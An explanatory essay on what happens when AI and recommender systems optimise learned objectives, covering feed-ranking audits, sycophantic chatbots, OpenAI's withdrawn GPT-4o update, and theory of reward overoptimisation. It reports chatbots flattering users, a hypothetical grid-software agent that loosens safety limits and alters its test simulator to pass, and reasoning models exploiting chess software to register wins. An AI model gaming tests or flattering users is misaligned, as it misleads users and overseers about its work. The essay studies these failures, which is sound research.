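In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how this ranking affected 806 American users in February 2023. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

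Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their personalised timeline without displaying those tweets. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They then showed each participant both sets, mixed in random order, and asked about every tweet. The second set reflects people's own choices about whom to follow, so it is a baseline for measuring what Twitter's ranking added.

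| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with reverse-chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Hostility towards the political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |

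Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when tweets are ranked by engagement than when they are shown in chronological order. Judged by what users said they wanted, engagement ranking was very slightly better than chronological order overall, but worse for political tweets. The anger expressed in political tweets was also 0.75 SD higher under engagement ranking.

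The overall figure mildly supports the comparative claim, since the average tweet chosen by the algorithm was a little more welcome than the average recent one. But this gain was small compared with the increase in readers' anger, which was more than four times as large. Anger is not always bad for people, and a report of real corruption should probably make its readers angry. That defence is less convincing here, though, because readers were less keen to see the political tweets that the algorithm picked.

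Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preference. Each participant had rated about 20 tweets. The researchers scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards out-groups, and readers felt happier and less angry, sad and anxious.

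However, most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed like this could make people more comfortable while reinforcing what they already think. Breaking ties between equally welcome tweets in favour of the less hostile ones reduced hostility sharply without this increase in one-sidedness. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so a tie-breaking rule can change the feed a lot without overriding a user's stated preferences.

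The simulation was exploratory, and Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of the 20 available tweets. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if more had been available. People also reported their preferences and feelings in the same sitting, so someone who disliked a tweet may have rated it badly on every question. This is less of a concern for the findings about the tweets' content, because GPT-4 labelled emotion and hostility from the text alone, and those labels led to similar conclusions.

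The audit as a whole has other limits. It measured feelings about single tweets at one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Guess and colleagues (2023) studied the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram over periods of up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political groups, so brief reactions to tweets may fade. The algorithm also influences the chronological baseline, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them and authors may learn to write what it rewards.

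*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 715 American users, suggests that the gap between engagement and stated preference was not unique to Twitter in 2023. The study compared the values expressed in posts with how much X's ranking amplified those posts. It describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold, and attributes the feed's misalignment to tensions within engagement itself. If this is right, a platform could not fix the misalignment by predicting engagement more accurately.

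### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot can win approval by telling people that they behaved well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or was considering. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

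One of the datasets consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Because of this selection, the rate at which humans sided with the poster was zero, so the comparison can't show how much more lenient models are in general. It does show that the models' approval was poor evidence that a poster had behaved well.

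Another dataset contained 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The typical model took a clear position on only about 1,400 of them. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position, which is a much smaller share of all the descriptions.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to be either affirming or critical. The researchers checked that the affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

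People who discussed a real conflict with the affirming chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who talked to the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 0.46 points higher for quality and rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to return to it. The first two effects were larger for imagined conflicts, at 1.55 to 2.07 points for being in the right and 1.04 to 1.34 points for making amends.

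Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. A written apology is closer to real behaviour than a rating on a scale, although participants did not have to send their messages.

These experiments suggest that ratings can be uninformed. Participants often described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest when it was only repeating their own view. Someone who wants an impartial opinion and wrongly believes they have received one will give a high rating to something they did not want. Warning people that a reply comes from an AI doesn't seem to help. In one experiment, participants who were told this trusted the reply less than those told it came from a person, but its affirmation influenced both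 groups equally.

It is harder to say whether the affirmed users were worse off. Reddit users had agreed on who was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged who was at fault in the real ones. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues say they deliberately chose ambiguous and relatively low-stakes situations. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and people who blame themselves too readily could benefit from support. An apology also benefits the person who receives it, so willingness to apologise partly measures what is good for others. But a lasting quarrel with a friend usually harms both people, and the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

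The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't separate the harm done by affirmation from the good done by criticism, or show how either compares with not consulting a chatbot. They also measured people's intentions right after the conversation, so they would not have detected people changing their minds the next day.

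The study used a chatbot designed to be affirming, not one trained on the participants' ratings. The ratings only indicate the direction in which such training would push a chatbot's behaviour. Evidence from training itself has to come from released products.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of training on approval going wrong. The company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. OpenAI believes that the newly added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

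Giving user approval more weight can change which reply scores higher overall. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval is added to the main signal with a weight of 0.3, the frank reply scores higher, at 9.5 to 8.7. With any weight above 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher. This can happen even when both signals are useful and neither becomes less accurate.

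Before the release, OpenAI tested the update with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. These measures closely resemble the signal OpenAI had just added to training, so the good results were much weaker evidence that the update benefited users than good results from an independent test would have been.

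A few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave their concerns less weight than users' positive reactions. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. According to OpenAI, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a brief fault could reach many people.

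User feedback helped alert OpenAI to the problem that weekend, and the company says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its mistake was to treat approval of individual replies as a sufficient test of the whole model. OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy in its release evaluations, and to hold back a model over problems with its behaviour even when user tests look good.

The episode is limited evidence about welfare. Nobody can separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes, and OpenAI gives no figures for how much more the model flattered people or how many people it harmed. OpenAI's explanation is also an early assessment by the company responsible.

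### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Randomised trials of leaving social media come closer to measuring welfare, because participants report how they have felt over several weeks. For the 2019 version of *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues asked 2,844 Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to give up their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, then randomly chose some of them to do so.

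In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found that deactivating Facebook improved people's well-being. People who deactivated it spent more time socialising with family and friends and watching television alone, and they became less politically polarised. They also knew less about the news, which is a loss if knowledge is good in itself.

After the trial, people who had deactivated Facebook used it less and valued it less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that standard economic measures may overstate how much users benefit, because these measures infer the benefit from what people would pay or accept. The price participants demanded for deactivating revealed their preferences, but many may have formed those preferences without knowing what life without Facebook would be like.

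*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of each group $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

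Leaving Facebook improved the index of emotional state by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Facebook effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram effect is less certain because it did not pass the researchers' significance threshold after they corrected for testing 61 outcomes. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in a review that Allcott and colleagues cite improved emotional state by 0.27 SD, more than four times the Facebook effect.

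A small average effect can hide larger effects on some people. The gains seemed to occur mainly among people over 35 on Facebook and women under 25 on Instagram. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results need confirmation.

The design may have understated the effect. Deactivated accounts came back on 4 November, and the final survey ran from that day until 18 November, so someone who answered on the last day could have used the platform for two of the four weeks they were describing. But participants also knew they were in an experiment about giving up social media, which could have influenced their answers. The trial included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, and each left while their friends stayed. If everyone left together, people might miss the platform less, or find other ways to meet.

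Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a trial published in October 2024, participants who had deactivated Facebook reported higher overall well-being than the control group. Participants rated seven emotions, including joy, loneliness and boredom, and their satisfaction with life. Evidence that does not depend on self-reports is scarcer. In *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, an experiment by Marotta and Acquisti, online workers completed more tasks and earned more when software blocked popular social media sites during working hours.

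These trials provide good evidence that some people would feel slightly better with less social media. They are weaker evidence about optimising a learned objective, because deactivating Facebook removes friends' news, event invitations and advertisements as well as the ranked feed. Allcott and colleagues mention earlier research which found that Facebook's spread across campuses in 2004 and 2005 worsened college students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed then, so a feed trained on engagement cannot have been the cause. Some of the later harm could have a similar cause, such as users comparing themselves with others.

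In the 2020 trial, data from participants' phones showed that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with other phone use, much of which may also rely on learned objectives. It doesn't show how Instagram compares with time spent off the phone.

### Systems with a different target

Most of the favourable evidence concerns systems that give less weight to immediate engagement or approval. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month study, covering roughly 20 million posts, that compared three social media feeds. One feed maximised predicted engagement, in the style of X and Meta, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the research team designed, gave less prominence to people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive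 dialogue more likely. Participants answered weekly surveys about their experience.

The redesigned feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. Reducing toxicity was close to the team's goal for the feed, so that result mostly confirms that the design worked. Enjoyment is a better test because the team did not design for it directly. The result shows that removing some engaging but unpleasant material need not deprive users of anything they value. It doesn't show that they enjoyed the platform more or that their lives improved in other ways.

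Other research suggests that platforms could make such changes without losing engagement or users. Milli and colleagues cite a Twitter experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which moving hostile political posts down the feed did not reduce how often users liked or shared posts. They also describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that ranking partly by users' survey answers can improve retention. Retention does not measure welfare, but a change that helps users is more likely to last if it doesn't drive them away, because most platforms earn their money by getting people to view or click on advertisements, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) notes.

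In Cheng and colleagues' chatbot experiments, people who talked to the critical version were more willing to repair a relationship than those who talked to the affirming one, even though they liked it less. The critical version did better on this outcome, which was measured separately from users' approval, because the researchers had made it disapprove of what users had done rather than try to please them. Disapproval would still be no better than approval as a general objective. It suited the imagined conflicts because the researchers had picked people who were in the wrong, but a chatbot that criticised everyone would fail those who were in the right.

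### Comparing the cases

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they measured different things against different baselines.

| System | What it was built or trained to do | Independent measure | When | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's feed (Milli and colleagues) | Raise engagement | Feelings and stated preference for each tweet | While reading | Newest tweets first | More anger; tweets slightly more welcome overall, political ones less so |
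| Affirming chatbot (Cheng and colleagues) | Endorse the user | Willingness to make amends | Straight after | Critical chatbot | Less willing, though users liked it more |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Score well on several signals, including thumbs ratings | Testers' impressions and the company's review of its behaviour | Before release and days after | Earlier version | More flattery; withdrawn |
| Facebook and Instagram (Allcott and colleagues) | Raise engagement, in the case of the feeds | Happiness, depression and anxiety | After six weeks | Mostly other apps | Users felt slightly worse than those who left |
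| Redesigned feed (Northwestern University) | Reduce toxicity and the influence of constant posters | Enjoyment | Weekly for two months | Engagement-based and newest-first feeds | Less toxicity, no loss of enjoyment |

Quick reactions to a single tweet or reply were the signals that did worst. People give these reactions before they can know the content's later effects, such as a worse opinion of their neighbours or a longer quarrel with a friend. A feed based on what people said they wanted to see was calmer, but they also gave those answers on the spot, and the answers favoured their own side.

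None of these cases both isolates the effect of the learned objective and measures well-being over weeks or months. The Twitter audit isolates the effect of the ranking but records momentary reactions. The deactivation trials record how people felt over several weeks, but they remove the whole platform, so even combined with the audit they don't show that engagement ranking caused the 0.060 SD difference on Facebook.

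The researchers also chose situations where they suspected harm. Cheng and colleagues used conflicts in which the user was at fault, and Allcott and colleagues chose the weeks before an election. Approval may be a much better guide to whether a chatbot has helped when someone asks it to fix a spreadsheet, because they can soon see whether the spreadsheet works. The studies therefore show that optimising for engagement or approval can leave people worse off in some common situations, but they don't measure the overall rate of harm, which is needed to judge how likely harm is.

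A platform could fill part of this gap by randomly assigning users to an engagement-based feed or one that gives more weight to survey answers, then asking about their mood several months later. The trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 SD at the usual 5% threshold, or about 17,400 if ranking accounts for only half of that difference. An experiment with a few hundred users could easily miss an effect on well-being this small, which would still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

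## How strong optimisation separates an objective from its purpose

A learned objective can predict people's judgements well and still become unreliable once a system optimises for it. For example, training on Meta's heart predictor taught the chatbot to say goodbye too often. Goodbyes had presumably earned hearts because they tend to come at the end of good conversations, but saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation good.

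The reasoning behind Goodhart's law concerns the difference between observing and intervening. The correlation between goodbyes and hearts comes from conversations that people were having anyway. An optimiser changes which conversations take place, and the old data don't guarantee that the correlation will hold in the new ones.

Optimisation can also break the correlation between score and goal without changing what causes what. A reply may score highly because it is good or because the scoring function has overrated it. Among typical replies, overrating and underrating roughly cancel out. A system that searches many replies and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to pick an overrated one, and the longer it searches, the larger the errors it finds. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) therefore examines the correlation among only the highest-scoring options, and how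 it changes as the cut-off rises.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several attributes that a person values. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and it keeps shifting resources until it can't raise its score further.

Suppose a care robot has ten hours a day to divide between cleaning a home (x hours) and looking after its resident (y hours). The resident's utility is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before, and having almost none of even one of them is terrible. The robot's objective counts only x.

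| Hours of cleaning (the objective) | Hours of care | Resident's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The robot's score rises in every row. The resident's wellbeing rises until the hours are equal, returns to its starting level when cleaning reaches eight hours, and can then fall without limit. A developer who tested the robot only while cleaning rose from two hours to five would correctly find that the resident was happier when the score was higher.

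Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that full optimisation must end badly if two conditions hold. One is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This condition would fail if the resident's utility were x + y, because an hour of cleaning would fully make up for a lost hour of care, and utility would stay at 10 however the robot divided its time.

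The other condition is that something missing from the objective can fall low enough to do serious harm. If the law required three hours of care a day, the robot would stop at seven hours of cleaning. Utility would then be 3.04, so the resident would still be better off than at the start. If the legal minimum were one hour, utility would end at 2.20 and the resident would be worse off.

When both conditions hold, it makes no difference how the robot optimises or which attributes the designer includes, as long as some are missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. If the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7,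 the total is 16. It rises to 20 when all four equal 5, then falls to about 14 once the optimiser has reduced diversity and well-being to zero.

The model treats resources as fixed, so a gain in one attribute must eventually reduce another. Real systems can also make people more productive. If the care robot learned to do twice as much in an hour, even a split of nine hours to one would be worth ln 18 + ln 2, or 3.58, which is better than anything in the table. A system with an incomplete objective can therefore do a lot of good while it finds better ways to use resources. The danger is greatest once it can raise its score only by taking resources from attributes the objective leaves out.

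### How much a safe objective must specify

A designer can respond by adding whatever the objective left out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information this would take. In their model, the designer fixes an objective, r̂, in advance, and a very capable agent then learns how the world works and carries out whichever policy scores best on r̂. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. The true objective, r*, gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1.

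They define catastrophe using two baselines:

- *Contemporary value* is the best average r* score that an agent can achieve with a policy that contains no information about the world or about r*. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. It would be useless, but it would do little damage.
- *Primordial value* is the best average r* score that an agent can achieve by perfectly optimising an objective that contains no information about r*. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something that scored well on it and was terrible for people.

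Marklund and colleagues focus on situations where primordial value is close to 0 and contemporary value is well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

Marklund and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software to show how a sensible-looking objective could lead there. The agent's objective rewards few outages and success on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The company could forbid this particular trick, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

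Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about r* that r̂ must contain for the agent to reach the safety threshold:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

Here t is the threshold, b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and a is attainability. For each way the world might turn out to be, an agent that fully understood the world could bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging that probability over the ways the world might turn out gives one number for each outcome, and a is the largest of these numbers.

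If t = 0.5, b = 0.001 and a is one in a million, the expression in square brackets is about 4, so r̂ must contain about 4 million bits. The answer to a yes-or-no comparison carries at most one bit, so a designer who relied on comparisons alone would need at least 4 million of them.

A simplified case shows where these numbers come from. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the objective has to specify a safe outcome in every group. This takes about 10 bits per group, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10. With a threshold of 0.5, the specified outcome has to be safe only half the time, which takes about 4 bits per group.

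Attainability, a, matters much more than b. Reducing b by a factor of a thousand raises the requirement from 4 million bits to 9 million, whereas reducing a by the same factor raises it to 4 billion. A large company could collect 4 million comparisons, given that Han and colleagues trained their heart predictor on a million examples. But Marklund and colleagues think the true value of a is likely to be tiny. They suggest that a contingency plan for the coding agent would need millions or billions of outcomes, and that describing each might take terabytes.

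### Whether the bound applies to real objectives

The theorem assumes that the scores of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one outcome's score doesn't help predict another's. Real preferences aren't like this. Someone who doesn't want a blackout on Monday doesn't want one on Tuesday either. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known categories, where every outcome in a category has the same score. The formula is unchanged, except that *a* now refers to the most attainable category. They argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

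This argument is plausible for narrow categories but much less so for broad ones. An agent that understood the grid could nearly always bring about *some* outcome in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt. If the most attainable category had a = 0.5, the bound would fall from 4 million bits to 8. Eight bits might still not be enough, but the theorem would no longer give any reason to think a safe objective is out of reach. The main question is therefore how well people's judgements about familiar outcomes generalise to unfamiliar ones, and the theorem assumes an answer to it.

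Developers also have other sources of information. A chatbot's reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, much of it about what people want. A developer with only a few hundred thousand comparisons may therefore have far more information than the comparisons provide. However, a bit counts towards the total only if it is about r*, and text about ordinary life may reveal little about outcomes that only a superhuman agent could bring about.

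The designer in the theorem has to choose r̂ without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. In practice, developers collect ratings of what a system does, so they can concentrate on the outcomes that have become relevant. Marklund and colleagues agree that updating the objective during use should make the designer's task easier.

The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for r̂. Developers usually train a system for a limited time and then deploy it without further training, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. But some systems are already good at finding loopholes. Maier and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Alexander Bondarenko and others told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. When the models inferred that they could not win with legal moves, they often exploited flaws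 in the chess software to register a win.

None of this makes catastrophe likely with current learned objectives. The theorem is more useful as a reason not to extrapolate, because an objective that works well for a weak optimiser may contain far too little information for a strong one.

### Optimising less

One remedy for the danger of optimising r̂ too hard is to optimise it less. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can convey, there is some r̂ containing no more than that amount, and some limited level of optimisation pressure, with which the agent does better than contemporary value. They call this result Goldilocks' law. It requires only that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes differ in how good they are.

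To prove this, Marklund and colleagues calculate how the true score changes when the agent takes a very small step away from its starting policies. The true score initially improves at a rate equal to the average covariance between r̂ and r* among those policies, which is positive if the two scores tend to rise together. An ordinary correlation is therefore enough to justify the first step, but a developer cannot use it to work out how many further steps are safe. The theorem proves that a suitable objective and level of pressure exist, but it gives no way to find them or to estimate the gain.

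Developers usually limit pressure by penalising a system for departing from a base policy, as Ouyang and colleagues did. The standard measure of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x))

Here π₀(x) is the probability of reply x under the base policy and π(x) is its probability under the new one. The divergence is in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. For example, a policy that ranks the base policy's replies by r̂ and picks at random from the top 1% has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

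Such a policy is called a quantiliser, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. If a quantiliser picks from the top fraction q of the base policy's options, no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. The average amount of any kind of harm therefore can't grow by more than a factor of 1/q, even if r̂ doesn't measure that harm at all. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million uses and q is 1%, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000 uses.

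A limit on KL divergence protects against rare disasters much less than a limit on the largest change in probability, because it restricts only the average change. A policy could cause a disaster in 1% of uses, 10,000 times as often as the original policy, with a divergence of only about 0.08 nats.

A quantiliser is safe only if its base policy is. Its guarantee also weakens quickly if it applies the rule separately to each action in a long task. It could make some sequences of actions about a million times as likely as they are under the base policy by picking from the top half of its options at each of 20 steps.

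Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter limit, in which a robot must leave everything missing from its objective unchanged. Every increase in its score is then a real gain, provided the objective correctly weighs the attributes it includes. But the designer would have to protect things nobody has listed. The limit can also prevent useful changes. With all ten hours in use, the care robot could not take any time from care, so the resident would never get the better balance of five hours each.

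All these limits restrict change whether or not it hurts anyone. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) instead propose penalising harm relative to a default action, such as giving no treatment. They describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, so an objective that counts survivors scores them equally. But half of the people the second treatment kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

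Richens and colleagues would subtract an extra penalty for those deaths. This requires a causal model of what would have happened otherwise and a score for how well off each person is. If the developer used r̂ as that score, the penalty would leave out the same things that r̂ leaves out.

### Why the size of rare errors matters

How much pressure is safe depends on the kinds of errors r̂ contains, which its ordinary accuracy may not show. Suppose the quality of a chatbot's replies follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and two reward models each have a correlation of about 0.71 with quality. Model A regularly makes moderate errors, which follow a bell curve of the same width. Model B scores almost every reply perfectly, but one reply in 10,000 contains a quirk that raises its score for reasons unrelated to quality, typically by about 50 points and occasionally by several hundred.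 The developer generates some replies and gives the user the highest-scoring one.

| Replies to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Average quality with model A | Average quality with model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 3.1 | about 0 |

Model B is better up to 1,000 replies, so a developer who tested on that scale would choose it. With 100,000 replies, the winning reply almost certainly has the quirk and is, on average, no better than one picked at random.

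Model A's errors are light-tailed, but Model B's are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. They treat the learned score as the sum of true utility and an error. If utility is light-tailed but errors make the score heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while being no more useful than that policy.

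Suppose the probability that the error in a reply's score exceeds s points is 1/s². Errors of more than 1,000 points then occur in one reply in a million. A policy that produced such replies 1% of the time would raise its average score by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. It could also gain more than 10 points by producing errors of more than a million points once in 100,000 replies, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. The system can therefore satisfy almost any KL penalty by making its errors rarer and more extreme.

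When errors are light-tailed, a small divergence permits only a small rise in the score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of utility, and utility is light-tailed with no upper limit, then optimising harder by weakening the penalty on divergence can raise utility as high as we like.

To see which case was more realistic, the researchers examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 passages generated by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers then searched directly for extremely high-scoring text. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

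These findings are reassuring about Starling, but light-tailed scores are only evidence, not proof, that the errors are light-tailed. Both reward models are small by current standards. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors probably aren't independent of utility in practice. For example, if the changes that make replies more persuasive also make them less accurate, optimisation could do harm even without extreme errors. However, training may never find the catastrophic policies, and a developer can rule out extreme scores by capping the reward.

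Maier and colleagues review related results in which the outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. If the goal does, strong selection remains useful. This could apply to a search for new medicines, where a few candidates are worth far more than the rest. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance which case applies to a general-purpose AI system, because developers cannot write down the true goal and so cannot measure the tail of the error. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

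The argument for caution is good, but the claim about the default is weaker, because the underlying theorems cover only particular families of distributions and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues give some evidence of light tails. The proposed remedy is also hard to apply, because a developer who doesn't know where optimisation becomes harmful doesn't know how large to make the safety margin.

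### What holding back gives up

Limits on optimisation restrict good outcomes as well as bad ones. A quantiliser that makes a one-in-a-million disaster at most 100 times as likely puts the same limit on a one-in-a-million discovery. Marklund and colleagues see the great promise of superintelligence in its potential to do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. A base policy that imitates people would almost never do such things, so a system that stays close to it would rarely do them either.

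Everyday tasks can require a much smaller KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the base policy can improve average quality by at most σ√(2K). Two nats could therefore raise the average reply to about the 98th percentile of the base policy's replies, if r̂ were accurate. Doubling this gain would take at least 8 nats.

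Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the same formula also limits how far average quality can fall. A developer who wants a chatbot to write clearer emails may therefore get most of the available benefit with little risk of large losses. Someone who wants a cure for cancer would have to either optimise much harder or accept a much lower chance of success.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced an influential way to measure these effects. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its judgements, and then optimised against the proxies. Aouad and colleagues report that the gold score at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Beyond a certain point, it stalled or fell.

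According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation, which trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model, and when a system generates several replies and picks the one with the highest score. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem simply by changing their training method.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad and colleagues propose one in their September 2026 paper. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

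√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of ln M and K limits the gain, where M is the number of relevant comparisons and K is the divergence in nats. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can cover at most 2M replies, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. For example, if 300 comparisons are relevant to a prompt, the gain is at most about 3.6 standard deviations, and increasing the divergence beyond 6.4 nats can't raise that limit. With a thousand times as many comparisons, the limit rises to only about 5.2 standard deviations, and divergence stops helping beyond 13.3 nats.

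The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, another model wrote 600 replies, which they paired to create up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It also held when they added noise to the comparisons or changed the proxy's size or the optimisation method.

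This is good evidence that moderate optimisation brings real gains by the standard of whoever supplies the comparisons, and that more data allows somewhat more optimisation. But the formula describes a plateau, while Gao and colleagues saw the gold score eventually fall, so developers should not use it to predict how bad results could get beyond the limit. The experiment also uses a gold model in place of a person and treats its judgements as correct by definition, so it can't detect a proxy that learns a human rater's mistakes, such as approving of an assistant that hides its errors.

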